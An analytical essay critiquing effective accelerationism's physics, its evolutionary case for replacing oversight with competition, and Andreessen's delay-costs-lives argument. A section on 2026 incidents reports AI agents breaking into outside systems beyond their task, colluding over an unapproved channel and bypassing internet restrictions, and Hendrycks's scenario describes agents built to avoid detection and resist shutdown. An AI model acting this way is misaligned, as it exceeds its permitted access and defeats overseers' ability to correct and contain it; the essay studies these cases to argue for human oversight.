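Jezos and bayeslord write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind the Jezos account, said much the same on the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023. He said that configurations of matter that are better at acquiring free energy and dissipating heat are "exponentially more likely", and concluded that the universe is "biased towards certain futures" (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*).

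Crooks compares the likelihood of a process with that of its own reverse, whereas Verdon needs a comparison between different futures. A smashed glass will not reassemble itself, but this doesn't make glasses likely to fall off tables. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) raises the same difficulty about England's theory. Absorbing work makes a path more likely than its own reversal, but not necessarily more likely than a completely different path from the same starting point.

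### The formula for two outcomes

England and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked on the comparison that Verdon needs. Perunov, Marsland and England (2016), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, consider matter that starts in one state while an outside force drives it, and ask which of two outcomes is more likely after a given time. They write a version of Crooks's relation for each outcome and divide one by the other. The result is easiest to read in the preprint that Perunov, Marsland and England (2014) circulated under the same title. For outcomes A and B, it is approximately:

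ln(P(A) / P(B)) = ln(Ω(A) / Ω(B)) + ln(R(A) / R(B)) + (Ψ(A) − Ψ(B)) − (Φ(A) − Φ(B))

P is the probability of reaching an outcome and ln is the natural logarithm, so a positive total means that A is more likely and a negative total that B is. The right-hand side has four terms:

- The entropy term compares Ω, the number of microscopic arrangements that belong to each outcome. Disorderly outcomes have more of them, so this term favours disorder.
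- The reversal term compares R, the probability of going back to the start in the same time if the drive runs backwards. It favours the outcome that reverts more easily. This looks wrong at first, but a low barrier makes travel easier in both directions, so an easy way back is a sign of an easy way there.
- The dissipation term compares Ψ, the average heat released on the way to each outcome, divided by kT.
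- The fluctuation term compares Φ, which grows as the heat varies more from one path to another. Exactly, Φ = Ψ + ln⟨exp(−Q/kT)⟩, where the angle brackets mean an average over the likely paths. It counts against outcomes that dissipate a lot on average but unreliably.

In the published version, the first term measures how far each outcome is from thermal equilibrium, and the dissipated quantity is the work the outside force has done. The other parts have the same roles.

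Perunov and colleagues then make their case for adaptation. A large collection of atoms has a vast number of possible arrangements, so many of them should be equally roomy and equally easy to reach. Among these, the most likely are those whose formation reliably dissipated a lot of energy. How much energy matter absorbs depends on its shape, just as a child's swing absorbs more from pushes that match its rhythm. Absorbed energy can carry the matter over a barrier, and if the energy then escapes as heat, it can't carry the matter back. Over time, the matter accumulates changes that happened while it was well matched to the drive.

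There is some evidence that this happens. Perunov and colleagues cite their own simulation of a toy chemical mixture, which came to resonate at the frequency of the force driving it, and an experiment in which silver nanorods assembled differently under different colours of light. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) found the effect in a very simple quantum system, whose most likely final state was the one reached by absorbing the most work. But the researchers chose or built these systems. England wrote in 2015 that the assumption about equally reachable states was a speculative hypothesis that had to be tested in particular systems, and *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026) still calls dissipative adaptation a hypothesis.

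### When the barrier matters more than the heat

The argument works only if the other terms stay equal, and a small model shows what happens when they don't. Perunov and colleagues describe a particle that sits between a left-hand state and a right-hand state, with a barrier on each side. Let both barriers be 10 kT high. A drive moves the left-hand state and barrier up and down together, by 5 kT each way.

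When the drive is at its lowest point, the particle climbs only 5 kT to go left and then drops 10 kT, releasing a net 5 kT of heat. To go right, it climbs 10 kT and drops 10 kT, releasing no net heat. The climb back is always 10 kT from either side, so the reversal term is zero. At that point in each cycle, the particle is about 148 times as likely to hop left as right. In this model, more dissipation goes with a more likely outcome, as England's theory predicts.

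If the left-hand barrier rises by 8 kT and nothing else changes, a hop to the left still releases 5 kT of heat, but the particle has to climb 13 kT to get there and 18 kT to get back.

| Left-hand barrier | Reversal term | Dissipation term | Total | Likelier hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the right | 0 | +5 | +5 | Left, by about 148 to 1 |
| Raised by 8 kT | −8 | +5 | −3 | Right, by about 20 to 1 |

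The particle now usually goes right, where it dissipates nothing. Over a whole cycle, the left does worse in both cases. Any increase of more than 5 kT would have the same effect. The coal in the cellar stays unburnt for a similar reason, since burning it would release a lot of heat but it has a high barrier to cross first.

Anyone applying the formula to a cell, let alone an economy, would have to calculate the reversal term, which requires detailed knowledge of how the parts behave. *What is nonequilibrium?* (2026), a review of the field, describes a case in which the heat alone is not enough to predict which of two states a system will occupy more often, and physicists can design systems that favour either state. More dissipation is also not always good for living things. *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (2017) discusses models of how cells adjust to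 external signals, in which extra dissipation would destabilise the concentrations the cells depend on.

The step from dissipation to replication has a similar weakness. England showed in 2013 that an organism that copies itself must release at least a certain amount of heat, because copying is so hard to undo. It doesn't follow that matter that dissipates heat will start to copy itself. Perunov and colleagues say that their account is the same as Darwin's when a system already consists of things that copy themselves. In other systems, they expect adaptation without copying, as perhaps in sand dunes and hurricanes.

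### From a laboratory to the universe

The formula applies to a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings and receives useful energy from an outside force. Examples include a dish of bacteria that somebody shakes in a warm bath, and the Earth, which absorbs sunlight and radiates heat into space. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* points out that the formula does not apply to the universe as a whole, which as far as anyone knows receives no energy from outside and so can only run down. The result therefore cannot establish a "will of the universe", although it might still establish a tendency of matter on Earth.

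Even on Earth, a history of absorbing energy does not guarantee that a structure will go on absorbing it, as England himself wrote in 2015. A wine glass that resonates with a loud note absorbs energy very well until it breaks, and the result may be "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". Dissipation therefore need not keep rising, and close to equilibrium a driven system can even settle into the state that produces the least entropy. Jezos and bayeslord's argument requires a present and future tendency to capture more energy, but England's formula describes only how much energy matter dissipated in reaching its current state.

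Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people are far more efficient at producing heat than a rock of similar mass. A resting adult gives off about 100 watts, while a 70-kilogram boulder in full midday sun absorbs and re-emits about 70 watts, so the difference is smaller than his claim suggests. The difference grows when the fuel and electricity people use are included. But all human energy use is about 20 trillion watts, roughly one six-thousandth of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs and turns into heat anyway.

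A Type I civilisation on the Kardashev scale, running on sunlight, would use the energy in more interesting ways than bare ground does, but would eventually give off about the same amount of heat. Mercury is lifeless, yet it intercepts about as much sunlight as the Earth because its closeness to the Sun offsets its smaller size. This comparison is loose, however, because the formula compares two outcomes for the same matter under the same drive, and Mercury began as different matter.

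One reader of the LessWrong essay replied that dissipation should be measured over a smaller region than a whole planet. Sunlight passes through a box of air above a field, so a tree that grows into the box does increase the dissipation inside it. That seems right, and it may help to explain why some structures form in some places. But it supports a much narrower claim than the one in the *Notes*, because a tendency in one box of air doesn't show which future is likely for a planet. A Type II civilisation would more clearly increase entropy production, since most of a star's light otherwise travels through empty space without heating anything.

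### Black holes and a galactic civilisation

On larger scales, black holes hold the most entropy. A black hole's entropy is proportional to the square of its mass, as *Biocosmology* (2022) explains, so one large black hole has far more entropy than many small ones of the same total mass. Egan and Lineweaver's *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe* (2009) puts the entropy of the black holes in the observable universe at about 3 × 10^104, in units of Boltzmann's constant, compared with about 10^81 for all the stars. *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy* (2024) updates the estimates and adds that very large black holes left over from the early universe, if they exist, could hold more entropy than everything else counted.

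In the comments under the LessWrong essay, its writer imagines a Type III civilisation that captures all the power of the Milky Way and radiates it away at the temperature of deep space. The civilisation pushes a black hole off course to stop it merging with another near an inhabited system. Each black hole is three times as massive as the Sun, and their merger would have produced more entropy than the civilisation does in over three trillion years.

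The numbers in this calculation need correcting. Dividing the Milky Way's output of about 10^37 watts by a temperature of 2.7 degrees above absolute zero gives an entropy production of about 4 × 10^36 joules per degree every second, rather than the original 3 × 10^35. A black hole with the mass of the Sun has an entropy of about 1.4 × 10^54 joules per degree. One with three times the mass has nine times as much, so two of that size start with about 2.6 × 10^55. If gravitational waves carry off about 5 per cent of their mass, the merged hole has about 4.7 × 10^55. Preventing the merger therefore avoids an entropy increase of about 2 × 10^55 joules per degree, rather than the original 3 × 10^54.

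The two errors largely cancel, but the division was also wrong. The original figures give about 300 billion years, and the corrected ones give about 180 billion, still some thirteen times the present age of the universe. The writer also claims that such a civilisation would remain a net loss for its whole existence. That is less certain because it depends on how long the stars last and how cold space becomes.

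The objection still holds after the corrections. If the universe favored entropy, anyone who wanted to follow that preference should drop things into black holes. A kilogram of hydrogen that falls into a black hole of ten solar masses raises entropy by about 10^25 joules per degree. Fusing the same kilogram into helium and radiating the energy into deep space raises it by about 2 × 10^14. Jezos and bayeslord could reply that no black hole is within reach, and that barriers keep the Earth from collapsing into one. They would be right, but they would be conceding that barriers, rather than the amount of entropy a future would produce, determine which futures happen.

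The *Notes* also change what they measure partway through. Near the beginning, life captures free energy to "convert it to more entropy", but by the end civilisation is "converting it to utility". Utility can rise while entropy production falls. An LED bulb gives as much light as an old filament bulb for about a seventh of the electricity, and buyers prefer it because it wastes less. An accelerationist can answer that people spend the savings on something else that uses energy. They often do, but whether this cancels the saving across a whole economy needs evidence from economies. Britain's economy has grown by more than a third since 2000 while its energy use has fallen by at least a quarter, partly because other countries now make more of its goods.

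### From "is" to "ought"

Even if matter really did tend towards civilisations that use more and more energy, it would still be unclear why anyone should help. David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. The step from a thermodynamic bias to following the "will of the universe" is unexplained in the same way.

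A reader commenting on the *Notes* made the point with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines, explaining that the universe wills the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body to return to the soil. Even if his chemistry is correct, it gives her no reason to refuse treatment. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* makes a similar comparison with infant death, which was common throughout nature but which people still set out to prevent. The essay adds that somebody thrown out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey gravity. If people can choose to slow technology down, whatever pushes them towards more of it is not a law like gravity.

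Jezos and bayeslord call the thermodynamic tendency a bias, and people can act against a bias, just as a swimmer can go upstream with enough effort. Knowing about the bias helps people judge how hard it would be to resist, but they may still decide that the effort is worthwhile.

The best defence of the argument is to drop the moral claim and treat the physics as a forecast of what survives. Verdon comes close to this in the interview, where he says that the future will be "better and grander statistically, and we can make it so". On this view, groups that capture more energy outgrow and outfight groups that capture less. Farmers drove hunter-gatherers off most of the fertile land, and British steamships helped to defeat China in the First Opium War. Nearly everyone wants something to last, whether their family, their language or the human species. They therefore have a reason to attach it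 to a civilisation that grows, and the "ought" comes from that existing desire rather than from physics.

This version avoids Hume's objection, but it no longer rests on thermodynamics. Crooks's relation cannot be used to predict whether farmers will displace hunters, so the evidence for the forecast has to come from history and biology, which are less tidy. In 2020 researchers revived microbes that had survived on almost no energy in seabed mud about 100 million years old. Anyone making the forecast would have to explain when growth helps a thing to last and when using little energy does.

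It also means the argument no longer gives people a reason to pursue growth if growth might not serve their aims. Someone who wants humans to survive needs to know whether developing AI as fast as possible makes that more likely. A forecast that something that uses a lot of energy will exist doesn't help them, especially since Jezos and bayeslord would accept successors that are not biological. A theory of survival doesn't justify the word "better" in Verdon's sentence either. For example, a tumour captures energy and grows faster than the tissue around it, but it usually dies with the patient.

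The forecast also has to be weaker than Land's early view that nobody could stop capital, or the movement again has nothing to campaign for. But if regulators can stop growth, whether it happens depends partly on what people decide, and they can't use the forecast to make that decision. An accelerationist could say that growth will eventually prevail but that society loses something with every year of delay. This position is coherent, but it depends on how much is lost and who loses it, and thermodynamics can't determine either.

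## The argument that competition should replace human oversight

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord argue that competition corrects mistakes better than people in charge do. If they are right, there is little need for human oversight, meaning the ability of people to inspect, correct or stop an AI system through firms, regulators or courts. This argument borrows from control engineering and genetics, and it would still stand if their physics were wrong. It also bears on whether a government should license AI models, which a tendency of matter can't settle.

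### The case against central control

Jezos and bayeslord begin by arguing that officials usually predict the effects of a rule change with very simple models. The simplest assume that effects are proportional to causes, so that doubling a tax doubles the drop in sales. Real economies have delays and feedback, and people change their behavior to avoid the tax. Jezos and bayeslord also call such systems chaotic, which means that a tiny error in measuring the present grows into a large error in predicting the future. They think total surveillance wouldn't solve the problem, because officials would still have to fit what they saw into a model that a human could understand.

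This argument adds chaos theory to Hayek's objection to central planning, and it is much stronger against planning than against oversight, because overseers can respond to problems they didn't predict. A pilot can keep an aircraft level by correcting for each gust of wind without predicting the next, and a food inspector can close a kitchen that has rats without a model of the restaurant trade. The argument also applies to AI companies. If nobody can foresee what a new rule will do to a chaotic economy, nobody can foresee what a new AI system will do to it either, and a company that releases one to hundreds of millions of people is also making a sudden change from the top.

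They also compare a hierarchy to a tree whose "root nodes" are the people everyone else depends on. If those people are corrupt, they argue, bad orders reach every branch, and even honest leaders work from reports that lose accuracy on the way up. Soviet biology is a good example. In 1948 the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who had Stalin's support, got the country's agricultural academy to condemn genetics, and geneticists all over the Soviet Union lost their posts. American geneticists made mistakes too, but no single person could impose the same mistake on all of them.

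This seems to me the best part of the case, but AI companies have root nodes too. A market with four leading laboratories has four, which is better than one but still not many. Oversight also doesn't need a single root. In most democracies, a court can overrule a regulator, voters can replace a minister, and newspapers can publicly criticize all three.

Finally, Jezos and bayeslord argue that officials suppress variety because a uniform system is easier to control, but that such a system copes badly with change, so a looser rival eventually overtakes it. In a footnote they extend this argument to governments and imagine an archipelago of the investor Balaji Srinivasan's "network states" competing for members and capital. Regulation often reduces variety, but it can also increase it. In 1956 an American antitrust settlement made the telephone company AT&T license its existing patents free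 of charge, including those on the transistor, which helped other firms build on its research.

### What Fisher proved

Jezos and bayeslord defend the importance of variety by appealing to the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In their version, the average fitness of any population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Fitness means success in leaving descendants, and variance is the average squared distance from the mean. They conclude that a civilisation should keep its variance high if it wants to continue adapting.

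Their version leaves out two important qualifications. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen, 2020) gives the modern statement, in which the part of the change in mean fitness that is due to natural selection equals the *additive genetic* variance in fitness. This variance covers only differences from the summed average effects of individual genes, which parents pass on. If one farmer's sheep have more lambs because her valley had a mild winter, fitness varies between flocks, but the lambs don't inherit the advantage. Markets contain plenty of similar variation, such as when a firm grows because its rival's factory burned down, which gives other firms no useful method to copy.

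To see how the theorem works, suppose that an industry has equal numbers of slow and fast firms, and new firms copy their parent's type exactly. In each generation, a slow firm becomes one firm and a fast firm becomes three. Mean fitness, the average growth factor, is 2, and the variance is 1 because each type is 1 away from the mean. When generations don't overlap, the variance has to be divided by mean fitness, as *The causal meaning of Fisher's average effect* (2013) explains, so the theorem gives an increase in mean fitness of 1/2. Counting the firms gives the same answer, since one slow and one fast firm become one slow and three fast, and the mean of 1, 3, 3 and 3 is 2.5.

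Now suppose each fast firm also does harm of 4 to outsiders in every generation, perhaps by polluting a river. If we count a firm's growth as its benefit, a slow firm has a net value of 1 and a fast firm 3 − 4 = −1. The average net value starts at 0 and falls to −0.5 after one generation, because there are then three fast firms for every slow one.

| Generation | Slow firms | Fast firms | Mean growth | Gain in the next generation | Average net value |
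|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| First | 1 | 3 | 2.50 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 2.80 | 0.13 | −0.80 |
| Third | 1 | 27 | 2.93 | 0.05 | −0.93 |

Selection has raised fitness and lowered welfare. In this example, that happens whenever a fast firm's harm is greater than 2, because below that a fast firm still contributes more to welfare than a slow one.

The gains also shrink, because selection uses up the variety it works on. Mutation replenishes that variety in nature, but a market depends on inventors and new firms to supply it. Variety runs out sooner if the winners can buy their rivals or shut them out, so an accelerationist who took the theorem seriously would have a good reason to support antitrust law.

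Suppose next that a court makes the fast firms pay for the harm they do. Their returns no longer cover their costs, so they close, and the same competition now favours the slow firms. Competition corrects a company's mistakes when the people harmed can take their money elsewhere. An AI company whose chatbot writes faulty code will lose customers, but one whose chatbot helps a customer defraud strangers may not, because the strangers weren't paying for it. Someone outside the transaction has to make the company pay for that harm.

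O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, make a broader version of this complaint. They worry less about effective accelerationists' faith in technology than about their "blind faith in markets", because competition, profit and speed pull AI developers away from safety. They also object that e/acc would manage twenty-first-century technology with an eighteenth-century economic system. But an institution's age is weak evidence against it, since we still rely on courts, which are older.

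### When average fitness falls

Grafen's statement also covers only part of the change in mean fitness. Fisher attributed the rest to "deterioration of the environment", which includes changes that selection itself causes. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, illustrates this with a population in which selfish individuals do better than their neighbours but make life worse for everyone.

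In a hypothetical fishing fleet, half the boats are restrained and multiply by 2 each generation, while the other half are greedy and multiply by 3. The average is 2.5. Greedy boats make up 60 per cent of the next generation, which by itself would raise the average to 2.6, exactly as the theorem requires. But if the extra greedy boats leave fewer fish, and every boat's multiplier falls by 0.2 as a result, the average drops to 2.4. If the damage continues at the same rate, an entirely greedy fleet will multiply by 2, compared with 3 for an entirely restrained one. The theorem holds throughout, even though the fleet ends up growing more slowly.

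Fisher didn't expect average fitness to keep rising. *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (Frank, 2011) reports that he thought competitors' improvements usually cancel the gains from selection, because a species whose growth rate stayed well above zero would overrun the world. If hares and foxes both get faster, for example, neither species gains much. In a passage quoted in *Host–parasite coevolution*, Fisher also wrote that evolutionary changes in other organisms probably mattered more than changes in climate.

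*Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) contains a better defence of the accelerationist position. It compares selection to the training of neural networks. A training program adjusts each number in the network according to how much the error would change if all the other numbers stayed the same. The other numbers change too, but the method usually works well enough. Natural selection also finds good designs without anyone calculating the whole effect of a change, and markets arguably do something similar. But people choose the error that a training program reduces, and can choose another if the result is bad, whereas a market reduces whatever costs its firms have to pay.

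### Loyalty to the human form

Someone could accept all of this and still not mind if people lost the competition. Jezos and bayeslord don't mind whether people or machines carry intelligence forward. They argue in the *Notes* that human intelligence would never have appeared if every earlier species had feared "evolutionary forks from itself". Most human oversight of AI exists to keep the results acceptable to people, who have less reason to insist on a veto if a machine successor would be just as good.

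The point about forks is true but not very reassuring. *Homo erectus* may well have been our ancestor, and there are none left.

Jezos and bayeslord also need to show that the successors would have lives worth caring about. They say that "zombie" intelligences, which think without being conscious, would lose out to conscious ones in evolution. But they give no evidence that consciousness helps a system to compete, and nobody has a reliable test for it in machines. Even somebody who cared only about the amount of conscious life in the universe, whether or not it was human, would therefore have a strong reason to inspect AI systems before handing anything over to them.

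Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, finds similar views among prominent technologists. He cites an account that Google's co-founder Larry Page believes digital life is the natural next step in cosmic evolution, and quotes the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's remark that humans will not remain "the crown of creation". Hendrycks thinks that people who talk this way confuse evolution with progress. He adds that unrestrained selection would be bad for the AIs too. Evolution has produced claws, armour and toxins in arms races that often left the competing species no better off, and AIs might likewise use up their resources competing with one another.

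### Competing AIs as a safeguard

E/acc's adherents apply the case for competition to AI itself. They expect AI systems to serve people best when many of them compete for customers, and they think rival systems would contain a dangerous one better than a government could.

Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, also cites Fisher's theorem but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He agrees that a varied population of AIs would adapt faster, but worries about what it would adapt to. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems could easily meet all three, because companies build different ones, base new models on old ones and drop those that nobody uses.

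Hendrycks describes how this might go wrong in an ordinary office. A firm gives its advertising to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, and at first employees check everything it produces. After a year without a serious mistake, the checks look like a waste of wages, and a firm that keeps them has higher costs than one that doesn't. Some firms tell their agents never to break the law, while others in effect tell them not to get caught. The second group of agents has more options and will tend to earn more, so other firms copy those instructions. Agents that are awkward to switch off will also tend to last longer. He calls such traits selfish, meaning that they help a system to spread at the expense of others, whatever its intentions.

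An accelerationist might reply that competition among AIs is more like dog breeding than natural selection. People bred dogs from wolves by keeping the animals they liked, and they can do the same with software. Hendrycks answers that breeders can select only for what they see. Volkswagen's cars passed official emissions tests because the company had installed software that lowered emissions during the tests and let them rise on the road. Similarly, people could keep an AI that knows more than they do because it seems useful, whether or not it is.

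Hendrycks treats selection as assured once the three conditions hold and leaves only its intensity open, but the danger depends mostly on that intensity. Weak selection under attentive breeders produces tame animals such as spaniels. His historical evidence is also rather thin. He points out that people could read the rules in chess programs such as IBM's Deep Blue, while the neural networks that replaced them are largely opaque. This shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that selection made the newer systems more selfish.

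Hendrycks nevertheless thinks that AIs could help to restrain one another. He proposes an "AI Leviathan", named after Thomas Hobbes's word for the state, in which many AIs and people band together against any system that tries to dominate the rest. It would work only if no single AI were stronger than all the others combined, and the AIs might collude against people. He therefore wants humans to remain part of it and governments to regulate as well. Market competition doesn't create such an alliance by itself. Competing airlines, for example, don't ground each other's unsafe aircraft.

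### Gradual disempowerment

Hendrycks's scenario depends on AIs behaving badly, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future even if no AI plots to take control.

They start from why economies and governments serve people at all, however imperfectly. People have some deliberate influence through voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence that hardly anyone notices, because every institution needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of national output, and around 60 per cent of output goes to labour. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because thousands of strangers found it worth their while to grow, ship and brew it, and the buyer has money because somebody else needed their work. Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even dictators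 have to keep enough of them alive and cooperative.

If AI does the work more cheaply, people's influence weakens even if they keep all their rights. Wages shrink as a share of income, and markets produce less for people who have less to spend. A state funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to respond to its citizens' views. The companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind firms that let AI decide.

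They distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people stay comfortable, perhaps very comfortable, while AI systems make most of the decisions and most economic activity has little to do with human wants. In "absolute disempowerment", people also struggle to get necessities, because AI-run businesses can outbid them for land and energy. This argument is a serious objection to e/acc because it doesn't depend on market failure in the usual sense. Even if every AI obeyed its owner and every price were right, markets would still respond to people with money, and most people might have very little.

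The argument is weakest in its claim that those who resist competitive pressure will lose to those who don't. Land made much the same assumption about capital, although he looked forward to the result. A rule that binds every competitor can remove the disadvantage. An airline that put two pilots in the cockpit while its rivals used one would have higher costs, but regulators require two on all large passenger aircraft, so no airline is at a disadvantage. Such rules are harder to make between countries, and Kulveit and colleagues add that economic power can be used to gain political power, so firms might get a rule repealed.

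*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises another assumption in this kind of scenario, that technology progresses without interruption while people gradually lose power. The assumption seems doubtful, because millions of people who lost their incomes would still have votes for some time and would probably use them. Norway is also somewhat reassuring, since its government earns a great deal from oil and remains democratic, but it was a democracy long before it found the oil, and several oil states that were not already democracies are still autocracies. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this gradual loss of power.

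### Who watches the regulators

Accelerationists answer these objections by asking who would do the overseeing. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's story of the Baptists and the bootleggers. Baptists supported Prohibition because they thought alcohol was wicked, and bootleggers profited from it because it closed the legal bars. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are heads of large AI companies who want licences that small competitors can't afford. Andreessen's argument isn't wrong just because he also has a financial interest in it as an investor in start-ups.

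Regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator, does happen. From 1938 to 1978 the US Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes, and it didn't admit one new major carrier. Congress then removed most of these controls but kept the safety inspectors, and fares fell. Hendrycks uses the same industry as his model for AI regulation, because deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent over twenty years under the Federal Aviation Administration, though better aircraft must have helped. Airlines compete on fares and routes while inspectors decide whether an aircraft may fly. A government could similarly inspect the most dangerous AI systems without choosing which companies may build them.

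A deeper fear among accelerationists is that a government with sole control of powerful AI could do what it liked to its citizens. I think they are right to take this seriously, and many supporters of regulation take it too lightly. But a company with sole control would be no safer. If the largest computers produce the best AI, and the best AI earns the money for still larger computers, free competition could leave a single unelected company in control.

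### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, shared this fear of concentrated power but not e/acc's indifference to people. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he agreed that most technology has been very good for humanity and that delaying it usually does harm. He thought advanced AI was an exception because it could replace people as the most capable minds on the planet. He called his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential development.

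Buterin asks whether a technology makes it easier to attack or to defend. Better air filters and quick vaccines make it harder to start an epidemic, and secure software makes it harder to break into a hospital's computers. These technologies protect people without putting anyone in charge of those people, so he wants to speed them up ahead of technologies that favour the attacker. A market won't do this reliably. Somebody who buys a vaccine also protects the neighbours, who pay nothing, so manufacturers earn less than the vaccine is worth and make too little of it.

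He was also sceptical of relying on many competing AIs. Ethereum's developers had tried hard to keep any one company or program from dominating their system, and the experience made him worry that such a balance is unstable. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested legal liability for harm that AI causes. In case liability proved too weak, he also proposed a way to pause most of the world's large-scale computing for a year or two. Specialised chips would need new approval every week from several international bodies, which could approve only all the chips or none, so nobody could use approval to favour an ally.

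It is often hard to tell which technologies count as defensive. A program that finds weaknesses in software helps owners repair them and attackers exploit them, and whoever runs it first may benefit most. D/acc therefore still requires somebody to make judgements about technology, which e/acc's supporters hoped to avoid. The advantage of d/acc is that many people can make these judgements separately. A charity can fund air filters without a ministry's permission, and does no harm if it turns out to be wrong.

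### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from two leading laboratories accessed outside computer systems without authorisation, which gives some evidence about how correction works in practice.

The largest case began on 11 July, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the laboratory found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them. The research organisation METR then investigated and, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), counted about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved,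 and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), and a wider pause followed.

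Accelerationists can find some support in these incidents. OpenAI was at the top of this hierarchy, but it did not identify its own agents until four days after the victim had gone public. Hugging Face was a separate company with its own reasons to protect its security, and nobody had to appoint it as a watchdog. Anthropic published its account more than three months after its earliest breach. Human oversight was slow throughout, and human mistakes in setting up the tests caused some of the problems.

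But people did the correcting. OpenAI contained the Hugging Face attackers and stopped the September training run, and it could do both because it controlled the computers. A competitor had no such power, and a customer cancelling a subscription would not have stopped an attack in progress. The agents' conduct also gives little reason to hope that AIs will police each other. About 500 of the 1,200 stayed out of the attack, but more than half joined in and shared information through a channel they were never meant to have. This looks much like the collusion that Hendrycks feared.

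The Hugging Face agents were not a fair test of competing AIs, however. They all came from one company and were taking the same test, so they had no rival interests. A better experiment would use agents from different companies and reward some of them for catching the others.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with the company's safeguards against hacking switched off. The model completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). If competition between laboratories were selecting for restraint, the newer model should do this less often. But customers don't buy the version without safeguards, so the market may be rewarding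 OpenAI for the safeguards and having very little effect on the underlying model.

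## The argument that delay costs lives

Marc Andreessen argues that AI will save lives, so slowing it down lets people die. He appeals to something nearly everyone already cares about, whereas Jezos and bayeslord ask their readers to care about the growth of civilisation. His argument does not depend on Land's theory or thermodynamics, and anyone can check it with a few numbers.

### Andreessen's two essays

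In June 2023 Andreessen's investment firm, a16z, published his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He promises every child an infinitely patient AI tutor and every political leader an AI adviser. He also expects AI to help with problems "from curing all diseases to achieving interstellar travel", and concludes that developing it is a moral obligation.

Most of Andreessen's evidence is about human intelligence. Intelligent people tend to earn more and live longer, and he credits intelligence with raising the standard of living about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. That figure is much too high, since economic historians' estimates suggest that average income has risen perhaps twentyfold or thirtyfold. Only total output has grown by a factor of thousands, because the population is also far larger. People have also used their intelligence to make nerve gas. Andreessen expects AI to reduce deaths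 in war by helping leaders avoid mistakes. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who published an annotated copy of the essay, replies that countries at war often kill on purpose, and that AI would help them do that too.

Andreessen dismisses the fear that AI could kill everyone as a "category error". He writes that AI is code that people own and control, with no more goals than a toaster. His case depends on this, because if the risk is zero, delay can only do harm. But a system can do harm without being alive. A chess program has no feelings about winning and still beats nearly everyone, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 weren't alive either. Andreessen also complains, reasonably, that people who fear AI offer no testable hypothesis, but the same complaint applies equally to estimates of how many lives a future AI would save.

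In the second essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) borrows the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land and describes an upward spiral in which trade and invention make goods cheaper, people spend the savings on other things, and entrepreneurs hire workers and buy machines to supply them. He says this can go on forever because human wants are infinite. Unlike Land, he insists that the machine benefits people.

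His main evidence is that in 2019 the world had more jobs, higher wages and higher living standards than ever before. Population growth accounts for some of the jobs, but the rise in living standards is real and very large. But it happened in economies with drug regulators, factory inspectors and state pensions, so it supports markets without showing that they do better unsupervised. For the future he relies on Ray Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", according to which technological advances speed up further advances. He also calls for accelerationism to make sure that the law comes true, which implies that it might not hold otherwise.

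Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create. The estimate describes how producers and buyers divide the gains and excludes harm to anyone else. Nordhaus won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, which is a harm of that kind, and he wants governments to tax the emissions that cause it.

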